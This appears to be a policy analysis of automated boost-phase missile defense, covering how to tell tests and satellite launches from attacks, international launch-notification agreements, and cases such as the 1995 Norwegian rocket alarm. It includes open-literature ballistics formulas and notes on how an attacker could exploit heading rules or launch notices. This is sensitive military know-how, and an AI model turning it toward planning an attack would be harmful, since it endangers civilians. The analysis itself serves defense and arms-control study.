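The thesis is good evidence that a track contains enough information to separate gently accelerating liquid-fuel launchers from fast solid-fuel missiles, but weak evidence about liquid-fuel missiles and solid-fuel launchers. The method would not identify a weapon sent into orbit. It also would not separate missile tests from attacks, since tests and attacks both belong to the ballistic class.

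### Where the missile would land

To tell a test from an attack, the defender needs to know where the missile is going. Tracking software can continuously calculate a predicted impact point, the place where the payload would land if the engines stopped now. The missile's speed mainly determines how far away this point can be, a relation that follows from the geometry of an ellipse.

Let v be the missile's speed at burnout, R the Earth's radius (6,371 km) and GM the strength of the Earth's gravity (398,600 km³/s²). Then Q = v²R/GM is the square of the ratio of v to orbital speed at sea level (7.9 km/s). For simplicity, assume the missile burns out near sea level on an Earth with no air and no rotation.

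1. After burnout, the payload follows part of an ellipse with the Earth's center at one focus. Conservation of energy fixes half the length of the ellipse, a = R/(2−Q), whatever direction the missile is flying in.
2. The distances from any point on an ellipse to its two foci add up to 2a. The launch and impact points are both at distance R from the Earth's center, so both are at distance 2a−R from the other focus.
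3. The launch and impact points are therefore farthest apart when the other focus lies exactly halfway between them. The straight line between them then has length 2(2a−R).
4. If φ is the angle between the two points as measured at the Earth's center, the length of that line is also 2R sin(φ/2). Setting the two lengths equal gives **sin(φ/2) = Q/(2−Q)**. The distance along the ground is Rφ, with φ in radians.

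At 6.0 km/s, Q is 0.58 and the maximum range is about 5,300 km, not quite enough to reach Anchorage from North Korea. At 7.2 km/s, Q is 0.83 and the range is about 10,000 km, enough to reach Los Angeles. A missile accelerating at 60 m/s² gains the extra 1.2 km/s in 20 seconds, while its predicted impact point moves an average of about 235 km per second.

The formula also explains the burnout figures given earlier. The best angle is (180°−φ)/4, which is about 22 degrees for a 10,000 km flight. A missile moving at 6.9 km/s at an altitude of 200 km has the same energy as one moving at 7.2 km/s near sea level. When Q reaches 1, the range extends to the opposite side of the world and the best angle falls to zero, so the longest possible missile flight becomes an orbit.

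Barton and colleagues calculated the same effect for model ICBMs with a full range of 12,000 km, accounting for how each one accelerates. The table shows how far the payload would travel if the engines stopped early.

| Engines stop | Solid-fuel ICBM, lighter third stage | Solid-fuel ICBM, heavier third stage | Liquid-fuel ICBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s before burnout | 6,430 km | 4,580 km | 3,730 km |
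| 15 s before burnout | 7,310 km | 5,400 km | 4,500 km |
| 5 s before burnout | 9,980 km | 8,780 km | 7,740 km |
| At burnout | 12,000 km | 12,000 km | 12,000 km |

The liquid-fuel missile gains more than 4,000 km of range in the last five seconds of boost. On a flight toward Washington, its predicted impact point leaves Russian territory about 220 seconds after launch and reaches northern Canada about 13 seconds later.

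The interceptor has to launch before any of this movement begins. The solid-fuel missile with the lighter third stage is traveling at about 2.6 km/s when its first stage burns out at 65 seconds. By the formula, its payload could then land at most about 750 km away, whether the missile is headed for Chicago or empty ocean.

Waiting longer would not solve the problem, because the interceptor has to hit the missile while the predicted impact point is still short of the defended area. At 145 seconds, the latest time for protecting Boston from a Hwasong-18, the predicted impact points for the two solid-fuel models are only 3,900 to 5,700 km from the launch site. By the time the predicted impact point confirms that a missile can hit the United States, it is too late to stop the missile during boost.

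The defender could instead try to forecast where the missile will land after a full burn, but this requires knowing which missile it is and how its later stages perform. The two solid-fuel models have the same total burn time and full range, but if their engines stopped 15 seconds before burnout, their payloads would land almost 2,000 km apart. Barton and colleagues add that normal variations in propellant can change the burn rate by 10 percent, which could shift burnout by more than 15 seconds in a missile that burns for 170 seconds. Even a perfect forecast would give only the missile's maximum reach, because the missile could turn, fly a steeper path or stop its engines early.

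Wright cites Defense Department studies showing that long-range missiles could burn out in less than a minute. With a burn that short, the defender would know sooner where the missile would land, but the boost phase would end before an interceptor could reach it.

### North Korea's steep tests

A defense system can identify some tests early from the missile's angle of climb. North Korea usually tests its ICBMs on lofted trajectories, which go very high and come down relatively near the launch site. This lets it run a missile's engines for their full burn time without sending the missile over Japan and far into the Pacific. In July 2023, by North Korea's account, a Hwasong-18 climbed to about 6,650 km, flew for 75 minutes and landed about 1,000 km from its launch site.

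A missile needs a speed of about 8.0 km/s near sea level to climb that high. At an efficient angle, the same speed would carry the same payload anywhere on Earth. A heavier warhead would reduce the range, but the test still demonstrated a missile able to reach the United States. Its path was harmless to the United States because of the steep launch angle, which works out at about 5 degrees from vertical.

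Gravity bends a rocket's path downward, so a missile that is almost vertical at burnout has normally been at least that steep all the way up. It should therefore be distinguishable from an attack within seconds of detection. In the 15 seconds after detection, a missile climbing within 10 degrees of vertical would travel at most about 3 km horizontally, compared with 13 km for Barton and colleagues' solid-fuel ICBM flying at the same speed and an ordinary attack angle. Two satellites viewing the rocket from different directions should be able to measure that difference even with position errors of half a kilometer.

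The most persistent errors in López García's program were between ballistic and anti-satellite missiles. Steep ICBM tests may be especially hard to classify, because they resemble anti-satellite launches more closely than ordinary missile flights do. The simulated ballistic missiles generally had final angles below about 50 degrees, so the thesis does not show how the program would classify a nearly vertical one. A defense that only had to protect American cities could leave both steep tests and anti-satellite launches alone, but one that also had to protect satellites could not.

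An attacker might exploit such a rule by climbing steeply at first and then turning toward the United States. The missile would lose much of its range, because it would have used its whole first stage to gain height. Barton and colleagues did not include so large a turn in their examples, but they found that a missile that gave up half its range could still reach all of Alaska from North Korea. A steep start would therefore be better evidence that Chicago was safe than that Anchorage was.

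North Korea could also stop testing on steep trajectories. A full-range test would need an ordinary angle of climb, so it would lack the early sign that makes the country's usual tests recognizable.

### Headings and test ranges

Other countries can test over long distances without such steep paths. The United States fires the Minuteman III from Vandenberg toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Russia fires missiles from Plesetsk to the Kura range on the Kamchatka Peninsula, about 5,700 km away. China has usually tested its long-range missiles within its own territory, but in September 2024 it fired an ICBM into the South Pacific. A missile flying toward a known test range is less alarming than one flying toward a city, so its heading may help distinguish a test from an attack when its angle and speed do not.

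A defense system can estimate a rocket's heading early in its flight. If each position measurement were off by half a kilometer, the solid-fuel model's first 13 km of movement after detection would give its heading to within about 3 degrees. Position errors four times as large would raise the heading error to about 13 degrees, though averaging more measurements would reduce it.

Even a rough heading helps distinguish a North Korean satellite launch from an attack on the United States. The country's main space center is on the west coast, and its satellite rockets normally fly south over the Yellow Sea. A missile taking the shortest path to the lower 48 states would fly north or northeast. North Korea would have little reason to attack the United States from the south except with a weapon sent into orbit.

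Satellite launches from Plesetsk are harder to tell from attacks by their direction. López García lists six typical directions for these launches, including 5, 14 and 342 degrees clockwise from north, which lead to orbits that pass near the poles. Ignoring the Earth's rotation, the shortest paths from Plesetsk to Anchorage, Honolulu and Seattle start at about 6, 17 and 348 degrees. An ordinary Russian satellite launch can therefore leave in almost the same direction as an attack on the United States.

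Russian missile tests are easier to tell from an attack by heading. The path from Plesetsk to Kura starts on a heading of about 36 degrees, 30 degrees away from the path to Anchorage and nearly 50 from the path to Seattle. The path to Honolulu is closer, about 19 degrees away. With good tracking, a defender should be able to recognize the Kura heading before firing.

### Turns after the interceptor has launched

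A missile can still turn after it leaves the thick air. Barton and colleagues found that any of their model ICBMs could change its heading by 10 degrees in either direction with little loss of range. Kleppner and colleagues give examples in which a solid-fuel missile raises or lowers its path by about 20 degrees after 110 seconds and keeps at least 88 percent of its range. They note that such turns can also be partly sideways. Some American missiles routinely change course in this way.

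By the time of these turns, an interceptor fired at 75 seconds would have been in flight for more than half a minute. A defender who had held fire because the missile seemed to be heading for a test range would probably be too late to launch one. A missile on the path to Kura would have to turn 30 degrees to head for Anchorage, more than in the published examples. But Anchorage is only about 6,200 km from Plesetsk, so a missile with a 12,000 km range could lose almost half its range making the turn and still get there.

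A test may also include sharp maneuvers. Liquid-fuel engines are easy to shut down early, but solid fuel normally burns until it is gone, so a solid-fuel missile with a target well within its maximum range may swing off course to waste energy. Barton and colleagues simulated a third-stage maneuver that cut a missile's range from 12,000 km to 6,280 km, which they say would suit an attack on Alaska from North Korea. The same kind of maneuver could be almost as useful for testing a long-range missile between Plesetsk and Kura, so a sudden swing late in the burn is not good evidence of hostile intent.

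A test would be harder to tell from an attack if North Korea fired an ICBM at full range into the open ocean between Hawaii and California. The shortest path to Honolulu starts at about 82 degrees clockwise from north, and the path to San Francisco at about 49. A missile aimed midway between them would be only 16 or 17 degrees off either course, and it could turn that far late in its burn and still reach either city. At 75 seconds, the defender would know that the missile was climbing at an ordinary attack angle and was not, so far, heading for either city. If the standing order treated that heading as safe, an attacker could start on it and turn later, but an order to intercept would mean firing at a test.

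## Which launches must be announced, to whom and how early

A North Korean missile fired into the ocean between Hawaii and California would be much easier to recognize as a test if North Korea had announced it the day before, but no agreement requires North Korea to do so. Since the 1970s, governments have made various commitments to announce launches, some legally binding and some only political. Whether a launch must be announced depends on who is launching, the type of rocket and sometimes its direction. The strongest obligations apply to Russian and American missile tests, while satellite launches, which are far more common, mostly fall under weaker ones.

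### Russian and American missile tests

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Moscow on May 31, 1988, that took effect the same day and requires each country to notify the other at least 24 hours before every launch of an ICBM or a long-range submarine missile. The Federation of American Scientists archives the text as *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988). A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents had required notice only of missiles that would travel beyond the launching country's borders, according to the Arms Control Association. The 1988 rule also covers tests that begin and end inside Russia, such as those from Plesetsk to Kura.

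A notice must include the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The two governments send these notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they agreed in 1987 to set up for such messages.

The impact area is probably the most useful item for a missile defense, because tracking cannot determine it in time. The country giving notice describes the area with coordinates and chooses its size. The other items can be vague. For a submarine launch, the country may name only a sea, a bay or one quadrant of an ocean, which is roughly 40 million square kilometers in the Pacific. A notice is valid for four days starting on the planned date, so a notice for Monday also covers a launch on Thursday. The country need not report a cancellation or a delay within those four days. It also need not give the time of day or the type of missile.

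The agreement has no end date, and either side must give 12 months' written notice before leaving. Both sides were still observing it in August 2026, according to the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) by the HCoC Project Team, an EU-funded group that promotes a wider agreement, the Hague Code of Conduct.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired six months earlier, in February 2026. Its expiry ended the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side. It also ended the treaty's rules on inspections and data exchanges, which Russia had already stopped following in 2023. Under those rules, the two sides had exchanged telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test, for up to five launches a year. Losing this data could indirectly weaken a boost-phase defense, because the defender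 has less information for building a profile of each Russian missile.

The launch notices did not depend on New START. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, its foreign ministry said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. According to an official analysis of the first START treaty, also in FAS's archive, a country could suspend that treaty's own notifications during an "operational dispersal", when it moves its nuclear forces out of their bases in a crisis, but not its launch notices under the 1988 agreement. On paper, then, the duty to announce a missile test continues during a crisis, when a mistaken intercept would be most dangerous.

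### The warning center that never opened

The 1988 agreement does not cover satellite launches. Presidents Clinton and Putin tried to fill that gap in June 2000 with a memorandum on a joint data exchange center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would share what their warning systems detected. In 1995, Russian warning crews had briefly taken a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (American Presidency Project, 2000) includes among its aims preventing a missile launch caused by a false warning.

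The two foreign ministers signed a second memorandum in Brussels on December 16, 2000, to supply the center with launch notices. It called for notices before and after launches of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles. According to a joint statement carried by International Information Programs, a State Department information service, it also covered satellites that a government forces out of orbit and experiments in space that could disturb warning radars. Arms Control Today reported that some of the memorandum's commitments were legally binding and others voluntary. The two governments had a year to put it into effect, in time for the center's planned opening.

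The center never opened. The governments could not settle questions of tax and liability for the building work, and relations between them worsened. The notification system they designed around it has never operated as planned either. The United States and Russia therefore have no working bilateral duty to announce satellite launches to each other, including launches from Plesetsk that head in almost the same direction as an attack on the United States.

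If the center had operated, it would have helped a boost-phase defense mainly by giving advance notice of launches. Its officers were also supposed to share launch data in "near-real time", but an interceptor would have to be launched before the two teams could compare much of that data.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

The widest agreement is the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation. It began with 93 states in November 2002 and gained its 145th, Qatar, in March 2024, according to the HCoC Project Team's *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code*. The United States, Russia and India are members, but China, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Pakistan are not.

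Members promise to send a notice before any missile or space launch. They post it on an online platform, which Austria manages, according to the HCoC Project Team. The notice gives the general class of the rocket, the launch area, the planned direction and a window of time for the launch. Unlike the 1988 format, it states whether the rocket is a missile or a satellite launcher, which helps identify it. But it need not give the coordinates where a missile's warheads will land.

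Sources disagree about how early the notice must come. Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*, write that members agree to give at least 24 hours' notice. The project team says that the Code sets no clear deadline. Liang (2026), in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*, agrees with the project team and adds that members have privately discussed and recommended a 24-hour standard, which probably explains the confusion. A member that posts a notice an hour before launch has therefore not clearly broken its commitment. The project team also notes that the Code doesn't firmly define which missiles and space launchers need a notice, so a government could easily decide that a shorter-range missile doesn't need one.

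The Code is a political commitment, with no inspectors or penalties. Members send their notices to each other, so outsiders cannot work out what share of launches they announce, and there is no published compliance rate for estimating how reliable the notices are. The early record was poor, even for the United States and Russia, the two countries with the most experience of launch notices. The United States joined at the start but did not agree to announce most of its missile tests and satellite launches to the other members until 2010, more than seven years later. The Moscow Times reported that Washington hoped to encourage Moscow to do the same, after Russia had for years provided notices voluntarily.

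### Agreements in Asia

A binding agreement that China and Russia signed in Beijing on October 13, 2009, requires them to tell each other about all their satellite launches. It covers missile launches only when the missile has a range of more than 2,000 km and is fired in the general direction of the other country. Those directions are west, northwest, north and northeast for China, and east, northeast, south and southeast for Russia. Liang gives the lead time as 24 hours, and the Russian defense magazine *New Defence Order. Strategy* says that the notices cover completed launches as well as upcoming ones.

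The agreement was due to expire after ten years, but the two defense ministers extended it in December 2020. It now runs until December 16, 2030, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

Between 1980 and 2024, as Liang explains, China fired all its long-range test missiles toward targets in the west of the country, often without public notice. Since the 2009 agreement took effect, China has had to notify Russia, but not the United States, of such tests. Because of the direction rule, however, the agreement appears not to cover a Chinese missile fired east or southeast into the Pacific, so China would not have to announce that launch even to Russia.

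India and Pakistan have had a missile-test agreement since October 2005. Each must give the other at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window opens, the longest lead time in any of these bilateral arrangements. The notices go through foreign ministries and diplomats. The agreement covers surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea, including short-range ones, but not satellite launches or cruise missiles. Neither country may launch a test from within 40 km of the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, or plan an impact within 75 km of either.

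The HCoC Project Team still listed the agreement as operational in August 2026. But each party notifies only the other, so Pakistan has no duty to tell the United States about a test.

### China's Pacific tests

On September 25, 2024, China launched an ICBM, probably a DF-31, from Hainan. The missile came down near French Polynesia. It was China's first such test into the Pacific since 1980, according to *China test-launches ballistic missile from submarine in the Pacific* (Wu and Graham-McLay, 2026).

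China gave the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and France less than 24 hours' notice of the launch, according to Rodgers and colleagues. It had no standing agreement with the United States on launch notices, so it could decide whether and when to tell Washington, and how much to disclose.

The shortest path from Hainan to the waters off French Polynesia starts almost due east, within a few degrees of the path to Guam, an American territory with large military bases. A boost-phase defense protecting Guam would have tracked a known type of ICBM climbing at an ordinary angle on roughly the right heading for an attack. Without the notice, the heading would have given the defense no good reason to hold fire.

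China did much the same on July 6, 2026, when a submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile about 7,000 km into the South Pacific. Rodgers and colleagues say Australia got about 23 hours' notice but the United States and Japan got only a few hours. A State Department official complained to The Washington Times (2026) that the notice lacked details. At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the American representative said China had given no one more than two hours' warning, according to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). That conflicts with the 23 hours reported for Australia, but it may be accurate for the notice Washington received.

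China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, answered that the notice had been a goodwill gesture. According to the HCoC Project Team's account of the speech, China considers itself bound neither by its own past practice nor by a Code it never joined. This position seems legally correct, and it means that anyone writing a standing order to fire cannot assume China will give notice of its next test because it did so for the last two.

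At the same meeting, the United States and 40 other governments called on every country that launches ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles or space launch vehicles to give at least 24 hours' notice. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's foreign ministry, calls for the same details as the Hague Code and for clear warnings to aircraft and ships. If China accepted it, the United States would learn of every Chinese satellite launch at least a day ahead. But the statement creates no obligation, and all the governments behind it already belong to the Code.

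Rodgers and colleagues report that the United States, Britain and France have urged China since 2009 to join the Code, through regular meetings of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five have not reached a notification agreement through those meetings.

In September 2026, the American and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The announcement did not mention launch notices. Tserkovny's *The US and China prepare a memorandum to prevent military incidents* (2026), a Russian article that cites the South China Morning Post, reports that by mid-November the talks were moving slowly because of disagreements inside the American administration.

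Then on November 19, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has one sentence on this and, again, nothing on launches. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable. A launch-notice agreement would suit this dialogue, since Russia already has one with each of the other two countries. For now, neither China nor the United States has a known duty to announce any launch to the other.

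### Warnings to aircraft and ships

Rockets drop spent stages, and test missiles drop warheads, so governments publish warnings to keep aircraft and ships away. Pilots get them as notices to airmen, which close a block of airspace for a stated period. Ships get them through a worldwide radio and satellite service that divides the oceans into 21 regions, each with a coordinating country. International guidance recommends seven days' notice for temporary airspace restrictions and, where possible, five days for missile firings at sea. Both are longer than any agreement between rival governments requires, though the Hague Code encourages early reporting without setting a specific lead time.

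The warnings are also useful because anyone can read them. China has not joined the Hague Code, but an American analyst can still see when it closes an area of sea. The closed areas often lie in a line under the rocket's path, so the analyst can use them to estimate the rocket's direction.

A public warning exists to protect traffic and may not identify the rocket. Before the July 2026 test, China's maritime authority issued notices for both the Bohai Sea and the South China Sea, so even afterward the Institute for the Study of War (2026) could not tell which sea the submarine had fired from. Rodgers and colleagues infer from the warnings that China had considered two launches, one of which would have crossed Japan. China launched only the missile from the South China Sea. A test that stays over a country's own territory may need no warning at sea, which is one reason outsiders often learned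 of China's inland tests only later.

North Korea has used this channel for satellite launches. Before its attempts in 2023 and 2024, it told Japan, which coordinates the sea warnings for that part of the Pacific. In November 2023, however, its rocket took off more than an hour before the announced window opened. North Korea does not usually give such warnings for its missile tests.

### Who owes a notice to whom

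The table shows who is entitled to advance notice of a country's launches under the arrangements operating in late 2026. It leaves out public warnings. Notices to Hague Code members are a political commitment, and the others are given under bilateral agreements.

| Launching country | Satellite launches | Long-range missile tests |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Hague Code members | Russia; Hague Code members |
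| Russia | China; Hague Code members | United States; Hague Code members; China, if fired in its direction |
| China | Russia | Russia, if fired in its direction |
| India | Hague Code members | Pakistan; Hague Code members |
| Britain, France, Japan, South Korea | Hague Code members | Hague Code members |
| Pakistan | **No one** | India |
| Israel | **No one** | **No one** |
| Iran | **No one** | **No one** |
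| North Korea | **No one** | **No one** |

The operators of an American boost-phase defense would therefore have the most information about Russian missile tests, which come with a legally required notice and the coordinates of the impact area. They could expect some notice of Russian and Indian satellite launches. For Chinese satellite launches, they would have to rely on public warnings and any information China chose to add.

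An automated boost-phase defense would have the least advance information about launches by North Korea and Iran, the two countries American planners usually have in mind when they design a limited defense. Both test missiles without advance notice, as Rodgers and colleagues point out, and both also launch satellites. Defending against a rogue-nation attack, one of Golden Dome's two first priorities, would therefore involve the countries least likely to announce their launches.

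China would have a similar problem if it deployed the interceptor it reportedly tested in October 2026. The United States sends its launch notices to Russia and the members of the Hague Code, which do not include China. When a Minuteman III or a satellite launcher left Vandenberg, Chinese software would have to identify it from public warnings and data from China's own sensors.

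## How a launch notice could hold fire, and how it can fail

A launch notice usually arrives hours or days before liftoff, so a defense can do most of the interpretation in advance. Once the rocket is in flight, the software only has to check whether it is the one the other country announced, which takes almost no time once the software has a track.

American warning crews already check satellite launches against notices to airmen published at least two days before launch, according to Wright and Fetter. No public document describes how Golden Dome would automate this check, but the contents of existing notices suggest a simple procedure.

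### Matching a rocket to a notice

1. Staff enter the notice into a database. They record the launch site, the time window, the class of rocket and the flight corridor, which is the strip of the Earth's surface that the rocket should stay above. If the notice gives no corridor, they can draw one from the launch site through the closed areas of sea and airspace.
2. When a satellite detects a rocket, the software extends the track backward to estimate where and when the rocket took off. It then looks for a notice that covers both.
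3. If it finds one, it compares the rocket's heading with the corridor and, as far as the sensors allow, the booster with the announced class.
4. If these agree, the software withholds fire and marks the notice as used, so that a second rocket from the same site does not get the same protection.
5. The software repeats the check with every new position. A rocket that leaves its corridor loses its exemption, and the software then assesses it like any unannounced launch.

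The corridor has to be wide enough to allow for tracking errors. With position errors of half a kilometer, the heading of Barton and colleagues' liquid-fuel missile would be uncertain by about 5 degrees after 20 seconds of tracking. A corridor extending 5 degrees to either side would then reject about a third of the rockets flying exactly as announced, while one twice as wide would reject about one in twenty. The heading estimate improves as the track gets longer, so the software could start with a wide corridor and narrow it.

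Suppose a country announces a satellite launch from a coastal space center for Tuesday between 14:00 and 16:00. The rocket burns liquid fuel and should fly due south. At 15:40 a faulty valve stops the countdown. The country issues an amended notice that extends the window to 18:00, and the rocket takes off at 16:20, but the defender's staff do not enter the amendment until 16:30. The software detects a rocket at the right site, on the right heading, 20 minutes after the original window closed. A strict rule would treat this as an unannounced launch, and the rocket's safety would depend on whether the software could recognize it as a satellite launcher from its plume and trajectory within seconds. A tolerance of half an hour at each end would spare the rocket but also lengthen the exempt period from two hours to three.

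Now suppose the staff entered the amendment in time. The software matches the rocket to the notice about 65 seconds after liftoff and holds fire. At 150 seconds an engine fault pushes the rocket east, and by 170 seconds it is clearly outside its corridor. If it burns for as long as a Soyuz, it has more than six minutes of powered flight left. A defender with interceptors in reach could use some of that time to watch where the predicted impact point is heading, and a person might even have time to review the case. The defender has good reason to wait, because a failing satellite launcher can leave its corridor just as an attacking missile might.

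Waiting is riskier if the rocket is a missile. A Hwasong-15 heading for Boston would have to be hit within 260 seconds of launch, only 90 seconds after the software detected the turn. A solid-fuel Hwasong-18 would already have burned out. The software can therefore wait on a stray rocket only if it can identify the booster with fair confidence as a slow satellite launcher.

### Launches outside the announced time or path

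North Korea launched a satellite in November 2023 before the window in its launch notice opened. CSIS's *The Fruits of Kim-Putin Summitry* puts the launch at 10:43 p.m. on November 21, when the announced window ran from November 22 to December 1. The rocket was 77 minutes early, so even a one-hour tolerance would not have covered it. Japan had received the notice only a day before. *Statement by the Chief Cabinet Secretary on North Korea's Launch* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023) complains about the early launch and says the government warned the public through its emergency alert system. The rocket did fly south, so its heading would have been some evidence that it was harmless.

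The window was ten days long, so a defense that honored it would have exempted one southbound rocket launched from North Korea's space center at any time in those ten days. Shorter windows would leave much less time in which a missile could be exempted. China launched 93 space rockets in 2025, by Wright and Fetter's count. If each had a two-hour window, the windows would add up to about 2 percent of the year. With ten-day windows, China could have at least one notice in force almost all the time.

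On January 9, 2024, four days before Taiwan's presidential election, a Chinese rocket carrying a scientific satellite flew over the south of the island, and Taiwan's military sent an air-raid alert to mobile phones. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2024) explained that the rocket had flown a different path from the one the American aviation authority had predicted. The ministry judged the launch normal after booster debris turned up inside China. It is unclear whether China had warned Taiwan beforehand, according to The Space Review's *Space-related incidents during Taiwan's elections* (2024).

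The Taiwanese military was comparing the rocket with another country's prediction. A flight corridor predicted by outsiders can be wrong even when the rocket flies as its owners intended. This is a particular risk with Chinese launches, because an American defense would have to rely largely on public warnings of them. People can also introduce errors when they pass information on. The Chinese text of Taiwan's alert correctly described a satellite launch, but the English text called it a missile, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan's Defense Ministry mistranslates an alert, erroneously saying China launched a missile* (2024).

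### The Norwegian research rocket

The best-known failure of a launch notice happened on January 25, 1995. At about 06:24 UTC, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket, from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 km, which brought it into view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola Peninsula. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds that the radar detected the rocket and that, by all indications, the warning system raised an alarm.

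Norway had announced the launch five weeks earlier. On December 21, 1994, its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo that three research rockets would fly between January 15 and February 10, on any day from 5 a.m. to noon. The letter named the Black Brant XII and gave the areas where its stages would fall. The rocket took off at 7:24 a.m. local time, well inside the window, and flew in the announced direction. Software with the letter's contents in its database should have matched the launch to the notice.

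Podvig thinks the Russian radar crew most likely never received the notice, although it did reach Moscow. In The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*, a Russian foreign ministry official said his ministry had passed it to the Defense Ministry on December 28 and again on December 30. The Defense Ministry would not comment. Norway had told the embassies in its letter that no reply was necessary, so it had not asked anyone to confirm that the warning had reached the people who needed it. It later changed its notification procedures.

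The rocket's size and location probably contributed to the alarm. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, according to the Nuclear Museum, but the Black Brant XII was much larger than those. The letter mentioned its four stages but not its size or how high it would climb, so even a crew that had read it might have expected something smaller. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said in PBS Frontline's *Russian Roulette* that the Russian military takes any unidentified launch from that area seriously because American missile submarines sometimes patrol there.

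Accounts differ on what happened after the alarm. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that day that missile defenses had shot the rocket down, but Russia had no such defenses in the region, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal that connected him to his commanders, for the first time. Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on January 25, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the following day.

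Later writers made the incident more dramatic. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects accounts from both countries. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" in a 1999 book. Joseph Cirincione wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's senior officers were believed to have told him to launch. But Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, had written in 1997 that the alarm reached the briefcase but ended within minutes and reportedly never got to the crews at missile bases. Some Russian journalists suspected that the Kremlin had publicized the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power while its army was struggling in Chechnya.

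Podvig's account is the most convincing because it separates what the radar detected from what politicians said afterward. It also explains why a false alarm was unlikely to start a war. Even if the leadership's emergency network had been active, standard procedure would have allowed Yeltsin and his commanders to issue only a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. They would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before going further. In 2020, Podvig rated the danger at 3 out of 10.

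Russian officers had minutes to watch the rocket move away from their country, but an automated boost-phase defense would have to decide during the first part of a rocket's climb. If staff failed to enter a letter like Norway's into the system, nobody would have time to look for it.

### North Korea's 1998 launch

On August 31, 1998, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan without notice. The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Launches Staged Rocket That Overflies Japanese Territory* reports that American intelligence had expected the launch for up to two weeks because satellite images showed activity around the rocket's scaffolding. The United States had time to send ships and aircraft to observe it, but officials could not tell from this advance knowledge what the rocket would carry. A State Department spokesman called it a missile test that day, in a briefing summarized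 in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 1 September, 1998* (1998).

Four days after the launch, North Korea announced that it had put a satellite into orbit. By September 14 the State Department had changed its assessment and concluded that the country had tried to orbit a very small satellite and failed.

Japan examined the same flight, with American help, and reached a different conclusion. The Japan Defense Agency's *Response of the Defense Agency to the Missile Launch by North Korea* reports that the rocket flew lower and more level than an ordinary missile, and that a small object, apparently burning solid fuel, broke away near the end of powered flight without reaching orbital speed. Those are signs of a failed satellite launch. The agency nevertheless judged that the flight was probably a missile test, partly because North Korea had a record of missile development and no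 visible long-term satellite program.

The two governments disagreed partly about the launch's purpose, since a satellite launch can also test missile technology. A boost-phase defense would have had far less evidence than either government. The first stage dropped away one to two minutes after launch, and the defense might have had to fire an interceptor before then. The strongest signs of a satellite launch, the level path and the small final stage, became apparent even later.

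With a notice, both governments would have known to expect a satellite launch, but they might not have accepted it. In 2023 North Korea notified Japan of a launch, and Japan still condemned it because United Nations resolutions forbid North Korea to launch anything that uses ballistic missile technology. An exemption for announced satellite launches would therefore have to specify whether it covers launches that are illegal but are not attacks. It should cover them if the purpose of the defense is to stop attacks.

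### A weapon behind a valid notice

The problem is more serious when the notice arrives on time and the rocket flies exactly as announced, but the payload is a weapon. A FOBS weapon on one of a country's usual satellite rockets could pass every step of the matching procedure. Wright and Fetter conclude that the first clear warning might come only when the weapon fired its engine to leave orbit.

The launch would not necessarily look suspicious in a crisis. China and Russia together launched 110 space rockets in 2025, more than two a week. Wright and Fetter expect such launches to continue in a crisis because companies would carry on business and governments would replace or add reconnaissance satellites.

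The custom of publishing notices makes it harder to disguise a surprise attack as a space launch. Countries usually issue a notice to airmen two or three days before a launch. A government that decided to attack within hours could launch without a notice, which would undermine the disguise, or publish one and wait. During the wait, the crisis might ease, or the other side might move its leaders to safety.

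Wright and Fetter also point out a weakness in this protection. Space launches often slip, so a country can change its launch notices with little warning without seeming to do anything unusual. An attacker could issue a notice early in a crisis and keep revising it in case the crisis got worse. Wright and Fetter say it is unclear what would happen then. A defender could treat repeated revisions as a warning sign, but bad weather and faulty valves cause them too.

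Wright and Fetter consider such an attack extremely risky and think a government would contemplate it only in dire circumstances, such as when it believed a nuclear strike on itself was likely. Such an attack is very unlikely, but defending against decapitation attacks is among Golden Dome's first priorities.

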